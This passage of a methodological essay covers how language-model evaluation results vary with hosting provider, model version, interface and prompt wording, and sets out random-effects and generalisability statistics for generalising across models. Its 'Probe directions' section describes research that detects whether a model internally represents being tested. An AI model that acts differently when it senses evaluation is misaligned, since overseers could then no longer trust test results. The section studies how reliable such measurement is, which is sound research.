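The same paper describes a test that needs only the model's output, which is useful because many providers do not reveal probabilities. It relies on the few prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable, so the output alternates between them even at a temperature near zero. A tiny change to the model can break such a tie. Researchers could find these prompts before a study and repeat them afterwards to see whether the pattern of outputs has changed. But the test requires a low temperature, and the three GPT models in Xu and Wu's study do not accept a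 temperature setting.

### The same open weights on different hosts

Anyone can host an open model, so one name may cover dozens of services. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120B. Scores on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%. The six endpoints serving 8-bit or "Turbo" versions scored 9 points lower on average than the 13 serving 16-bit versions. AIME is a short test, so a single endpoint's score is imprecise, but these six also scored 5.5 points lower on the larger MATH-500.

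Tool calls can differ even more. In November 2025, Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, sent 4,000 requests to each of many hosts of Kimi K2-0905. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives the share of tool calls that fitted the schema and a score for how closely each host matched Moonshot's own service in deciding when to call a tool. These are some of the results:

| Service | Tool calls | Valid calls | Match with Moonshot's service |
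|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,274 | 100% | 84% (between reruns) |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | at least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72% | at least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 70% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84% | 51% |

Moonshot's service matched itself only 84% of the time, so a host at 80% may be working normally. Groq and Nebius were well below that, and Together made calls at about the right times but often in an invalid form. Moonshot competes with the hosts, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison. The figures are also a year old, and individual hosts may have improved. Still, Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, described such differences as widespread and traced many anomalous scores to wrong sampling settings.

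In a first attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, only 218 tool calls succeeded, compared with nearly 1,300 on Moonshot's service. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains the failures. vLLM had left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often continued the user's text instead. It also converted empty messages into a form that the model's template could not handle, and rejected some calls over small errors in their labels. After Moonshot corrected the template, about 1,000 calls succeeded with the same weights. Most of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the request had not offered, which Moonshot's service prevents with constrained decoding. So even for an open model, the name and weights do not fully specify what a study tested.

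A faulty host can also create a false difference between methods. Suppose each tool call has a 10% chance of being invalid, the harness does not retry, and both methods would otherwise solve every task. If method A needs three calls and method B needs five, A passes 0.9³ = 73% of tasks and B passes 0.9⁵ = 59%. A leads by 14 points on this host, but the two methods would tie on a host where every call is valid.

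### After a model is retired

Providers retire versions on published schedules, and customers then have to move to a successor or lose access. Hosting services can also drop open models quickly. According to Doubleword's *Kimi K2.6*, Doubleword retired the model on 30 October 2026, about six months after its release, and recommended GLM 5.3, which comes from a different developer. Researchers can still run Kimi K2.6 elsewhere because the weights are public. After a provider retires a closed model, outsiders usually have only the responses they saved.

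Researchers can still answer many questions from those responses. Xu and Wu released all of theirs, with the request settings, returned model identifiers and times, so others can correct an answer key, apply a looser scoring rule or use a different statistical test. Chen and colleagues found from the saved text alone that GPT-4's June code was better than its first score suggested.

Answering new questions requires access to the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor could test their 500 composite numbers only because OpenAI still offered the March version. In the 40-task example, researchers could use an archive to check whether B failed because of its formatting, but not whether A would also lead on new tasks, with a shorter plan or under another tool schema. Agents are particularly hard to study from archives because a different tool reply might have led the model to take another step, and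 the archive would not contain what came next.

For an open model, saved responses can also help verify a new installation. Researchers can send it the original prompts and compare its answers with the old ones, much as Moonshot compares hosts with its own service. They need several saved answers per prompt because answers usually vary between reruns.

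## Does a method's advantage survive the next generation of models?

When a provider retires a model, people who built a method around it have to decide whether to keep the method for the successor. The new model will probably score higher than the old one with or without the method, so a higher score does not show whether the method still helps.

### Three courses a method effect can take

In the 40-task example, method A (plan first) scored 70% and method B (call functions at once) scored 55%. Suppose a successor model scores 75% with B. The effect of planning could then take any of three courses:

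| Course | B on the new model | A on the new model | Method effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishes | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Persists | 75% | 90% | +15 points |
| Grows | 75% | 95% | +20 points |

The effect of a reminder to plan would vanish if the developer had trained the new model to plan without one, but it would grow if a better model wrote better plans and followed them more reliably. A method's effect is most likely to persist when the method supplies information that the model cannot work out itself. An effect can also turn negative if instructions that made the old model more reliable hinder the new one.

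A function's signature, which gives its name and arguments, is a good example of missing information. In *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024) had models write 221 Python functions and tried five additions to the prompt in all 32 combinations. The signature helped most. The tests call each function with specific arguments in a specific order, which a model has to infer if the prompt leaves out the signature. GPT-4o's best combination, the signature with two examples of inputs and outputs, passed 57.5% of the tasks, compared with 51.7% for the examples alone. The additions had broadly similar effects on two models of the previous generation, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. A more capable model may infer the arguments more accurately, but it still has no way to determine which order somebody else chose without being given the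 signature.

### The rise and decline of chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, has followed two of these courses in turn. When *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) introduced the method, it worked only in large models. On many reasoning tasks, larger models did hardly better than smaller ones with an ordinary prompt, but much better with a chain of thought. A reader in 2022 could reasonably have predicted that the method would become more valuable as models improved.

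Developers then began to train models to reason this way. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), chain-of-thought prompting now works on smaller models than it used to, partly because of this fine-tuning. A *reasoning model* writes a chain of thought before every answer, so a user who tells it to reason step by step is asking for something it already does.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering*, measured what this did to methods designed for earlier models. They ran published methods on GPT-4o and on o1-mini, an early reasoning model. These are some of their results on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, averaged over three runs:

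| Method | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 90.4% | 93.9% |
| Chain of thought | 91.5% | 94.1% |
| AgentCoder | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| AgentCoder without test results | 87.8% | 89.6% |

The chain of thought helped GPT-4o solve about two more problems and o1-mini less than one more. In AgentCoder, one agent writes the program, another writes tests, and a third runs them and reports the errors so that the first can try again. Without that feedback, AgentCoder did worse than a plain request on both models. Its useful part was therefore the test results, which gave the model information it did not have when it wrote the program. This benefit also shrank, from 5.9 points on GPT-4o to 1.2 on o1-mini, although o1-mini had only 6.1 points left to gain.

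In another task, models wrote short descriptions of Java code, and a language model rated the descriptions from 1 to 5. Asking each model to criticise and correct its own descriptions raised GPT-4o's rating from 4.14 to 4.42 but lowered o1-mini's from 4.23 to 3.76.

In the chain-of-thought test of o1-mini, Wang and colleagues gave the model a chain of thought written by GPT-4o, because OpenAI did not allow users to request one from o1-mini. They therefore tested whether another model's reasoning helps o1-mini, which is a slightly different question. Both models are also long out of date, so the study is evidence that such effects can fade, but it does not measure their size today.

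Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, reports that a prompt that helped GPT-4o hurt GPT-5. The study compared a prompt that only asked for step-by-step reasoning with one that added strict rules, such as using only the numbers in the problem and no outside common sense. On school mathematics problems, the rules raised GPT-4o's score from 93% to 97% but lowered GPT-5's from 96.4% to 94.0%. Khan suggests that the rules stopped GPT-4o from making unwarranted assumptions but made GPT-5 read the problems too literally.

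The evidence for the first half of this reversal is weak. The prompts scored differently on only four of 100 problems. The prompt with rules did better on all four, but that gives an exact p-value of 0.125. The scoring program also looked first for the label "Final Answer:", which only the prompt with rules requested, and often had to take the last number in responses without it. The loss on GPT-5 is better supported, at 31 problems out of 1,317. However, Khan's model identifier is dated October 2024, ten months before GPT-5 came out, so readers cannot tell which model produced the result.

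### One prompt against 35 published techniques

Two studies in 2026 examined more methods. The larger, *What Survives the Next Model?* (Salsabil, Saha and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a newer model with a single prompt could match techniques just published at the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE). Of the conference's 321 research papers, 133 introduced a technique that used a language model, and 47 of these had data that Salsabil and colleagues could use and afford. They drew 35 of the 47 at random.

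For each paper, a language model read the text and at least one example of the technique's input and output, then wrote two prompts. The first described only the task, and the second also listed the steps of the paper's technique. Nobody revised the prompts after seeing the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, answered each item in one call, with no tools or retries. Salsabil and colleagues then compared the better prompt's result with the one in the original paper.

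The prompt did better in 13 cases and worse in 13. In the other nine, it did better on some datasets or measures and worse on others. Salsabil and colleagues conclude that a single prompt can effectively replace between 37% (13 of 35) and 63% (22 of 35) of the techniques.

The upper figure is generous. One of the mixed cases is EchoFuzz, a tool for finding vulnerabilities in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). EchoFuzz found 103 of 111 vulnerabilities with no false alarms. The prompt found all 111 but raised at least 176 false alarms, so few users would consider it a replacement. The lower figure may also be slightly high. One of the 13 wins is over a program-repair technique that beat the prompt by 20 points in Java, one of eleven programming languages, so the result looks mixed by the study's own definition.

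The outcome depended strongly on how the original technique worked. Some techniques count under more than one strategy, and the table omits two small groups whose results were evenly divided:

| Strategy of the original technique | Prompt won | Mixed | Prompt lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate several answers and select one | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Divide the reasoning into stages or agents | 5 | 3 | 1 |
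| Return test results or other checks to the model | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Supply facts about the project or program | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Apply specialised rules or procedures | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Two papers illustrate the contrast. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota had a small language model judge candidate programs and choose the best. Their technique solved 61.9% of a set of Java problems with GPT-4.1 mini, while a single prompt to Sonnet 4.6 solved 78.9%. Another team looked for smart contracts that would accept the same digital signature twice and so pay out twice. Their software traced which parts of the contract affected the signature check, then passed the result to DeepSeek-V3. This method had an F1 score of 88.5 out of 100, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A single prompt scored 40.0, and a prompt that described the tracing procedure scored 28.0.

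These comparisons are rough. Salsabil and colleagues spent at most $15 per paper, which paid for the full dataset in 15 cases, 10% to 70% of it in 16, and 5% to 7% in four. They compared the score on each sample with the original score on the whole dataset, not item by item, and ran no significance tests. One of the 13 wins was by 90.9 to 90.1. They also excluded 19 papers because the inputs were too large, and a single prompt would probably have done worst on those.

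Contamination may also have raised the prompt's scores. In all four papers that used HumanEval, which has been public since 2021, the prompt beat the technique and scored at least 99%. Sonnet 4.6 may have seen the problems in training, but so may the older models, and Salsabil and colleagues could not estimate how much this mattered.

### The comparison that is missing

Even with perfect samples, these results could not show whether the techniques still help. That would take four scores:

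| | Without the technique | With the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | O₀ | O₁ |
| New model | N₀ | N₁ |

The original papers supplied O₁, and Salsabil and colleagues measured N₀. The difference between the two has two parts:

N₀ − O₁ = (N₀ − O₀) − (O₁ − O₀)

The first bracket is the improvement from the old model to the new one, and the second is the technique's effect on the old model. A positive result therefore means that changing models raised the score by more than the technique did on the old model. In the planning example, N₀ − O₁ is 75 − 70 = 5 points in every row of the table at the start of this section, whether planning has become useless on the new model or more useful than before. The comparison can't show the technique's effect on the new model, which is N₁ − N₀, because nobody measured N₁.

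The study supports a narrower but useful claim, that a simple prompt on a newer model can overtake a complicated system within about a year. That is enough for someone choosing between the published system and the prompt today. But a researcher deciding whether to keep developing the technique needs N₁, because the model judging candidate programs might add several points to Sonnet 4.6 too.

The 13 losses are just as hard to interpret. Sonnet 4.6 could not run any software, and Salsabil and colleagues expect that simple tool access would close much of the gap in some areas. They also expect newer models to amplify the effect of techniques that supply extra information, which would be the third course. They ran none of the techniques on the newer model, so this prediction is untested.

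Their closest approximation to N₁ was the prompt that listed the technique's steps. It did better than the plain task description for 12 papers, worse for 14, and had mixed results for nine. This suggests that describing a technique to a newer model often doesn't help. But some techniques depend on running tests or tracing programs, which a prompt alone doesn't do, so the full techniques might still help.

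Researchers need only N₀ and N₁ to decide whether to use a method on the current model, so they can decide even if the provider has retired the old one. To say that the effect has changed, they also need O₀ and O₁. It is also worth running the method twice on the new model, once as published and once with adapted prompts. If only the adapted version helps, the underlying idea still works but needs different prompts.

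### Older and newer models in three families

Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, measured all four scores. They partly replicated the study by Khojah and colleagues, testing a plain request and four prompting techniques on three pairs of older and newer models. The first technique, few-shot prompting, adds two example inputs with their outputs. The second asks for step-by-step reasoning. The third, contrastive chain-of-thought prompting, adds correct and deliberately wrong examples of reasoning, and the fourth asks the model to express its reasoning in code.

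They ran every combination three times and could use 195 of the tasks. The table gives the average number of tasks that each technique gained or lost compared with the plain request, first on the older model and then on the newer one:

| Technique | GPT-3.5 → GPT-4o | Qwen2 → Qwen2.5 | Mistral-7B → Mistral-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | +8.3 → +2.3 | −4.0 → +1.7 | +7.3 → +9.3 |
| Step by step | −1.0 → −1.7 | −2.3 → −1.0 | +6.7 → −3.0 |
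| Contrastive | +6.7 → +7.7 | −3.7 → +4.7 | +4.3 → +9.7 |
| Reasoning in code | −6.0 → −2.7 | +0.3 → −1.3 | +5.3 → −3.3 |

The few-shot gain shrank in the GPT pair and grew in the Qwen pair. Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the benefit of prompting techniques changes differently across model families, with newer GPT models needing them less and newer Qwen models still benefiting. They report each gain as a percentage of the plain request's score. By that measure, the gain fell by 7.4 points for GPT and rose by 7.9 for Qwen. Each change is about six tasks, or 3 percentage points in the score itself.

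Changes this small may well be noise. In three identical runs with the plain request, Qwen2.5 passed 69, 74 and 75 tasks. Nine of the 12 changes in the table are six tasks or fewer. If two prompts disagreed on 10% of the tasks, the standard error of a change between models would be about six tasks, and none of the 12 would be statistically significant. Even if the largest change, for step-by-step reasoning in the Mistral pair, is not noise, it may be due more to the models' difference in size than to their difference in age, because Mistral-Large has about 123 billion parameters and Mistral-7B about 7 billion.

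The contrastive results are another reason to doubt that GPT-4o had stopped needing examples. Contrastive prompts also contain correct examples, so their benefit should have shrunk too if it had. Instead, their benefit rose slightly, from 6.7 tasks to 7.7.

The replication also disagrees with the original study about GPT-4o itself. These are the two sets of results on the same 195 tasks:

| Prompt | Original study | Replication | Difference |
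|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 47.7% | 42.3% | −5.4 points |
| Few-shot | 51.6% | 43.6% | −8.0 points |
| Step by step | 47.2% | 41.0% | −6.2 points |

GPT-4o scored 6.5 points lower on average in the replication than in the original study, and its few-shot gain was about a third as large. The original gain was 3.9 points, or nearly eight tasks, almost the same as the gain Rudyk and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5. If they had used the original figures for GPT-4o, they would have found that the gain hardly shrank from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

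Rudyk and colleagues do not establish why the scores fell. They sent their requests through the OpenRouter gateway and limited each response to 1,024 tokens, and the name GPT-4o covers several releases. Any of these could have contributed. Two measurements of the same named model therefore differ by about as much as the supposed difference between generations. They also did not test adding the function signature, which seems the addition most likely to remain useful.

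### The case of AutoVerus

Salsabil and colleagues open their argument with the example of *AutoVerus* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024). AutoVerus is a team of agents that writes mathematical proofs showing that software in the language Rust does what it should, with different agents for different kinds of error. A program called Verus checks the proofs. AutoVerus with GPT-4o proved 137 of 150 small programs correct, while direct prompting of the same model proved 67, so the method effect was 47 percentage points.

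The next benchmark, *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025), had 849 much larger tasks from eight real software systems. AutoVerus, now running on o4-mini, proved only 20% of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved 81% without AutoVerus. Salsabil and colleagues attribute the 81% to "a single, straightforward prompt" and conclude that one generation of models had made the technique obsolete.

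As in their own study, the technique and the prompt ran on different models. Here the prompt also had much more help, because it started a general coding agent that could run Verus, search its library and keep trying until the model stopped. Sonnet 4.5 ran Verus about ten times per task and rarely produced a correct proof on the first attempt. The comparison is therefore between two agents, only one of which had the newer model.

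A third result helps to separate the causes. With a similar general agent, o4-mini proved 17% of the tasks, so AutoVerus had an advantage of only about 3 points on that model. Most of the 61-point gap must come from the change of model. AutoVerus on Sonnet 4.5 is still missing, but Yang and colleagues ran something close to it. They extended AutoVerus with a planner and many more specialised agents, and tested the new system on five models:

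| Model | General agent | Specialised agents | Method effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | 41% | +24 points |
| Qwen3.5 | 25% | 45% | +20 points |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 56% | +6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 58% | −6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 67% | −13 points |

(The effects are calculated from task counts, so the last differs by a point from what the rounded percentages give.) With 849 tasks, this reversal is very unlikely to be due to chance. For the four OpenAI and Anthropic models, each effect is significant on its own (p < 0.001). The benefit falls as the model's score with the general agent rises, and release date seems to matter less. Qwen3.5 is the newest of the five, but it is weaker than GPT-5 and gains 20 points.

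A likely reason is that the specialised agents correct mistakes that stronger models rarely make. With the general agent, o4-mini's final proof contained syntax errors in 38% of tasks and Sonnet 4.5's in 0.9%, so Sonnet has little need for the specialised system's syntax tutorial and repair agents. The specialised system also makes the model fix one error at a time. In one task, Sonnet 4.5 needed ten such steps and ran out of time, whereas with the general agent it wrote a 53-line change and finished in two and a half minutes.

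In that example, the specialised system also had to stop after 20 steps or 20 minutes, whereas the general agent had no such limit, which may explain part of Sonnet's loss. The specialised system was also much cheaper, at $1.47 per task for Sonnet 4.5 compared with $5.61, so the comparison might look different on a fixed budget. The strongest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.5, proved 94% with the general agent, but Yang and colleagues did not run it with the specialised system, to save money.

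The same figures contain an example of the third course. The general agent is also a method, one that leaves most decisions to the model. It trailed the specialised system by 24 points on o4-mini but led it by 13 on Sonnet 4.5, since a better model makes better use of that freedom.

Other results from the benchmark show how much supplying missing information helps, and how that changes with a stronger model. For 17 functions, human experts had written part of a proof. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of these when it could see the partial proof, but only six from scratch. Many other tasks came with *lemmas*, smaller results that the experts had used as stepping stones. On 460 such tasks, removing the lemmas lowered Sonnet 4.5's score from 71% to 57%, but Opus 4.5's only from 92% to 87%. Lemmas become less useful as models improve because a strong enough model can find them alone, although Opus 4.5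 spent an average of $52 per task when it worked without them. No amount of reasoning will reveal the order of a function's arguments, however, because it depends on a choice that somebody made.

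## How many models, interfaces and dates does a general claim need?

In the examples so far, method effects changed with the model, the tool schema, the harness and the date. To claim that planning first helps language models in general, researchers therefore have to test several models and include the differences between them in the uncertainty. The same applies to dates and to *interfaces*, meaning the tool schema and harness together.

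### The parts of one result

Multiply the per-task scores of +1, 0 and −1 from the 40-task comparison by 100, so that their average is the method effect in percentage points. The score d on task i, with model m, interface s and date t, then has these parts:

d = δ + M_m + S_s + T_t + I_i + e

Here δ is the average effect over everything the claim covers. M_m is how much more or less than average model m gains from planning, and S_s, T_t and I_i are the matching deviations for the interface, the date and the task. The remainder, e, is chance plus the effects of particular combinations, such as a model that gains only in one harness. If the researchers test k models, a interfaces, b dates and n different tasks, in N paired runs altogether, the variance of their average is roughly

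Var(average) = σ²_M/k + σ²_S/a + σ²_T/b + σ²_I/n + σ²_e/N

where each σ² is the variance of one part. In the 40-task study, k, a and b are all 1. Extra tasks shrink only the last two terms, so the first three would be just as large with 4,000 tasks.

The researchers can't estimate σ²_M from one model either, because they observe only the sum δ + M_m. With a lead of 15 points, the average effect across models could be 15 if the tested model is typical, 5 if it gains 10 more than average, or −5 if it is very unusual and gains 20 more than average. Testing more tasks would make the estimate of the sum more precise but wouldn't separate δ from M_m.

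With two models, a study can estimate the standard deviation between models, but only imprecisely. Even without any noise from the tasks, the 95% interval would run from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. With five models it would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times, and with ten from 0.7 to 1.8 times.

### Clark's words and Yarkoni's video

Psychologists met this problem in experiments with words. Researchers might ask 50 people to respond to 20 nouns and 20 verbs, find faster responses to the nouns, and conclude that people process nouns faster. In 1973 Herbert Clark pointed out that the usual analysis allowed for differences between people but not between words. Another 20 nouns and 20 verbs might give the opposite result, however many people took part. Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

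Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, compare two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. One reports a stronger response to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and the other reports a stronger response to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would prefer the general title, but the usual analysis supports only the specific one. Adding participants makes the overstatement worse, because it narrows the interval around a difference that may be specific to those words. In simulations with large differences between stimuli, accounting for them reduced the standardised effect by 41% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 81% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that ignoring one source of variation can, in extreme cases,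 produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives.

A *fixed* factor must stay the same for a repeated study to address the same question. A *random* factor has levels that stand for a wider population, so a replication could use others. In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni (2020) used these definitions to extend Clark's argument from words to every feature of a study that researchers intend to generalise over, including the task, the instructions and the laboratory.

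Yarkoni's main example is a replication with more than 2,000 people at 31 sites. Participants watched a video of a crime, and those who then described the culprit's face were worse at recognising it later. Everyone saw the same video, so the study could not estimate how much the effect varies between videos. Yarkoni reanalysed the data assuming a variance of 0.05 between videos, less than the 0.075 estimated between sites, and the interval for the general effect then included zero. The effect may still be real, but the general claim depends on assuming that the choice of video hardly matters. A study that runs 4,000 tasks on one language model likewise cannot estimate how much its results vary between models, so a general claim based on it depends on assuming that the choice of model hardly matters.

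The claim determines whether the model is a fixed or a random factor. Mandujano Reyes treats it as fixed, which suits a comparison of six named models. The model has to be a random factor for the claim that planning helps language models, because another team could test the same claim on different models.

### A worked example with five models

Suppose the researchers repeat the planning comparison on five models, with about 130 different tasks for each, and find effects of 15, 6, −2, 9 and 2 points, each with a standard error of 5 points.

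The average is 30/5 = 6 points. The effects differ from it by 9, 0, −8, 3 and −4 points, so their variance is (81 + 0 + 64 + 9 + 16)/4 = 42.5. Chance within each model accounts for 5² = 25 of this, which leaves 17.5 for real differences between models. The estimated standard deviation between models is therefore √17.5, or about 4.2 points.

The data give different intervals for three different questions:

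| Question | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| What is the average effect on these five models? | √(25/5) = 2.2 | 2 to 10 points |
| What is the average effect on models of this kind? | √(42.5/5) = 2.9 | −2 to 14 points |
| What is the effect on one new model of this kind? | √(17.5 + 8.5) = 5.1 | −10 to 22 points |

The researchers can conclude from the same data that planning helps on average if they treat the models as fixed, but not if they treat them as random.

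The last row is a *prediction interval*, the range expected to contain the method effect on a new model. It is based on the sum of the variance between models (17.5) and the variance of the average (42.5/5 = 8.5). The usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small for five models, so the interval for the average uses 2.78, from the t distribution with k − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom, and the prediction interval uses 3.18, from the conventional k − 2 = 3. The t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom also gives about a one in six chance that planning would harm a new model. The prediction interval is for the true effect on that model, and the effect measured in another 130-task test would vary more, from about −17 to 29 points.

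These figures are based on the assumptions that the five models are independent draws from the population in the claim, that true effects follow a roughly normal distribution across models, that the standard errors are accurate, and that each model worked on its own tasks. The figures do not cover other interfaces or dates.

Even the 4.2 points are uncertain. If all five models had the same true effect, chance would produce at least this much spread about 15% of the time, and the 95% interval for the standard deviation between models runs from 0 to 18 points. Testing five models can be enough to cast doubt on a general claim, but it is rarely enough to estimate precisely how much the effect varies between models.

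### Dividing a fixed budget

If money limits the researchers to 600 paired tasks (one run of each method per task), they can give all 600 to one model or divide them. The variance of the per-task differences in the 40-task study was 0.3275, or 3,275 in squared percentage points, so chance and the choice of tasks contribute 3,275/600 = 5.5 to the variance of the average in every case. Only the contribution from models changes:

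| Models | Tasks per model | Variance from models | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 17.5 | 4.8 points |
| 3 | 200 | 5.8 | 3.4 points |
| 6 | 100 | 2.9 | 2.9 points |
| 12 | 50 | 1.5 | 2.6 points |
| 60 | 10 | 0.3 | 2.4 points |

The researchers could calculate the first row only by taking the 17.5 from another study. Most of the improvement comes from the first few models, and with only ten tasks per model, the researchers would learn almost nothing about any single one. Adding a model also takes time to set up access and check that its calls work. If that takes as long as c paired tasks, the most efficient number of tasks per model is √(c × 3,275/17.5), which is about 97 for c = 50.

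The number of models also determines how far the researchers can generalise. With 100 different tasks per model and the same variation between models, the 95% intervals extend this far on either side of the estimate:

| Models | Average effect | Effect on a new model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±18 points | ±74 points |
| 4 | ±11 points | ±24 points |
| 6 | ±7 points | ±14 points |
| 10 | ±5 points | ±11 points |
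| 20 | ±3 points | ±9 points |

The formula gives no prediction interval for one or two models, because k − 2 is then zero or less. Adding more models can't shrink the interval for a new model below about ±8 points, because models' true scores differ.

### Sharing tasks, interfaces and dates

Researchers usually run every model on the same tasks. Some of those tasks may favour planning regardless of the model, and adding models does not average out that part of the error. If that part makes up a fifth of the 3,275 (655), six models on the same 100 tasks give a variance of 17.5/6 + 655/100 + 2,620/600 = 13.8. The standard error is then 3.7 points, compared with 2.9 if each model had separate tasks, and it would stay above √6.55 = 2.6 even with unlimited models.

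Shared tasks make it easier to compare two models because the error common to both cancels. The standard error of the difference between their effects falls from 8.1 to 7.2 points. Shared tasks are therefore better for testing whether models differ, but separate tasks are better for estimating the average effect across models. Researchers who want to do both can give every model some common tasks and some of its own.

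Using a single interface causes a similar problem. If the effect of planning varied between interfaces with a standard deviation of 4 points, running all six models in one interface would add 16 to the variance and raise the standard error from 2.9 to 4.9 points. Dividing the same tasks among four interfaces would reduce the standard error to about 3.5 points, provided the researchers have verified that the tool schemas are equivalent.

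Dates are harder to sample, because nobody can test next year's models today. Repeating a study some weeks later can reveal changes in a provider's service. A new model version counts as another model. To claim that a method's effect has changed between versions, researchers need scores with and without the method on both.

### Generalisability theory

Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out a general framework for such problems in 1972. *Generalisability theory* treats each choice in a measurement, such as the test questions or the examiner, as a *facet*. Researchers first estimate how much variance each facet contributes, then calculate how precise other designs would be. The *generalisability coefficient*, written Eρ², measures how dependably a study ranks the things it compares. For several methods tested on k models with n separate tasks each, it is

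Eρ² = σ²_method / (σ²_method + σ²_method×model/k + σ²_rest/(kn))

The coefficient, Eρ², runs from 0, where the ranking is all error, to 1. For example, ten prompts might have true average scores with a variance of 16. Differences in how models respond to the prompts add 9, and chance adds 25 with 100 tasks. On one model, Eρ² is 16/(16 + 9 + 25) = 0.32. Unlimited tasks on that model would raise it only to 16/25 = 0.64. Six models with 100 tasks each would raise it to 0.74, and at least nine would be needed to reach the conventional target of 0.80.

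A stricter version, the *dependability coefficient* Φ, also counts errors that raise or lower every score together. These errors don't affect a ranking, but they matter when people compare a score with a fixed threshold. Both coefficients depend on how much the compared items differ, so ten almost equally good prompts will have a low coefficient even in a precise study. With only two methods, a prediction interval is usually more informative.

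### Depression ratings

*Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, October 2026) applied this theory to models that estimate depression from interviews. Lin combined 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 "raters", and applied each to the same 189 interviews. The participants had also completed a standard questionnaire, on which a score of 10 or more suggests depression.

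In the main analysis, which covered 330 of the raters, the choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variance in scores, and stable differences between participants accounted for 10.5%. Scores from one model with one instruction and one format had a dependability of 0.11. Averaging over all 11 models, five instructions and three formats raised it to 0.53, or 0.55 when the models also read the interviews in two versions. In 86 new interviews, models again accounted for more of the variance (26.2%) than participants did (13.0%).

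Much of the disagreement came from how high or low a model tended to score. Typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked participants about equally well, but one would flag 24 people in 100 as depressed and the other 80. After Lin reset each rater's threshold using 40 participants with known questionnaire scores, disagreement between pairs of reasonably accurate raters fell from 40% of participants to 20%, but the raters still differed over which people to flag.

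Two of the changes that Lin tested resemble method effects. An instruction to treat unmentioned symptoms as absent lowered the median share of flagged people by 27 points. The share fell in 10 of the 11 models, which is reasonable support for a general claim about the direction of this effect. Reversing the meaning of the answer letters, which should change nothing, moved the share by a median of 21 points and by up to 85. All the models had at most 21 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so larger models may vary less.

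### Probe directions

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël found a more extreme case in August 2026. Some researchers try to detect whether a model represents that it is being tested. They record its internal activity under prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe ordinary use, then subtract one average from the other to get a *direction* in that activity. They score each model by how well its direction separates new examples of the two situations, and compare the scores across models.

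Noël wrote six prompts of each kind and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the tasks identical. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pair, with 21 pairs positive and 15 negative. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether the score rises with size, and both results fall within this range.

Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. With one prompt pair and one sample of items, the generalisability coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it to only 0.021, but unlimited prompt pairs would raise it to 0.541, because the models responded very differently to different prompts. In an analysis of seven models from three families, the coefficient for comparing families with a single prompt pair was 0.00002, so such a comparison contains almost no information about the models.

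When Noël added a fourth family, that coefficient rose to 0.640. Noël rejects this as a measure of reliability because every model in the new family has fewer than 2 billion parameters, so the coefficient mixes differences between families with differences in size. A coefficient can therefore look much better only because researchers added unusual models.

The figures for Qwen2.5 come from only four models. In Qwen3 and OLMo-2, the correlation was again positive in some cases and negative in others, but the model's share of the variance rose to as much as 13.1%. Variation between prompts was important in all three series, though its exact share differed.

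### Averaging over a factor or reporting it

Researchers can average over a factor, such as prompt wording or model, or give a separate result for each of its levels. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, first released April 2026) bases the choice on how people use the factor. Wordings of the same request are interchangeable, so researchers should average over several and include their variation in the standard error. People choose a model or temperature deliberately, so Messing treats these as fixed and recommends reporting how much the result changes with them.

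For planning, this means averaging the effect over different wordings of "write a plan first" but reporting it separately for each model. Researchers who want to make a claim about untested models also need the variance between models. Messing's intervals include variation for new judges (models that score other models' answers), so they are too wide for claims about only the judges tested.

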